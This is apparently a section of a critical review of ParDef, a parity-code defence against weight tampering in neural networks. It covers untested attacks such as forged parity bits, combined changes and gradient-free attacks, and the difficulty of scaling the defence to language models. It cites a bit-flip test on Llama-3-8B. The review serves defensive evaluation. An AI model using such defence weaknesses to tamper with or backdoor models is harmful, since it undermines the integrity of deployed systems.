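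The tests therefore don't indicate whether ParDef stops a backdoor or the hidden loss of robustness that Yu and colleagues caused with small shifts.

#### Forged codewords and mixed attacks

None of the attacks rewrites the parity bits to match the altered weights, although anyone who knows the code could do so. Testing this would be simple and would show how much of ParDef's protection depends on the attacker not changing the parity bits.

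Rahaman and colleagues tested a different attacker, who knew the code. On a small language model, when this attacker also knew which weights shared a block, it took about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to the unprotected model. When a key hid the grouping, the decoder undid every attack of up to 1,300 errors. An attacker who had the key could break blocks again, though each error then did less damage.

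The joint attacks on ParDef use knowledge of all three of its parts, but each makes only one kind of change. No test combines bit flips, altered channels and shifts in the remaining weights in the same file. The tests also don't include attacks that work without gradients. Galil and colleagues found that their data-free attack fully or largely bypassed the published bit-flip defences they tried.

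#### Language models

Duan and colleagues leave language models to future work, and their largest test network has about 22 million weights. Rahaman and colleagues tested their defence on ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. In one test, 160 bit flips cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the MMLU exam from 70% to 37%, and the decoder restored the original score. Their defence covers only bit flips, but their tests show that testing a coded defence at this scale is practical.

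Noisy inference may be the hardest part of ParDef to scale up. It adds little running time because it runs five versions of a small network as one batch. Five noisy copies of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would take up 80 GB, unless the program added the noise one layer at a time. A single copy of a large model can also use all of a graphics card's computing capacity, in which case five copies would take nearly five times as long to run.

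#### Comparisons and replication

The earlier defences in the comparison were all designed against bit flips. Duan and colleagues did not compare ParDef with a signature check or with training the network to withstand small weight shifts.

The paper links to a public code repository, which could show how the channel attack picked its targets, which budgets the removal test used and how rejected models were scored. As of early December 2026, about six months after the paper appeared, there seems to be no published replication of these results or reply to them.
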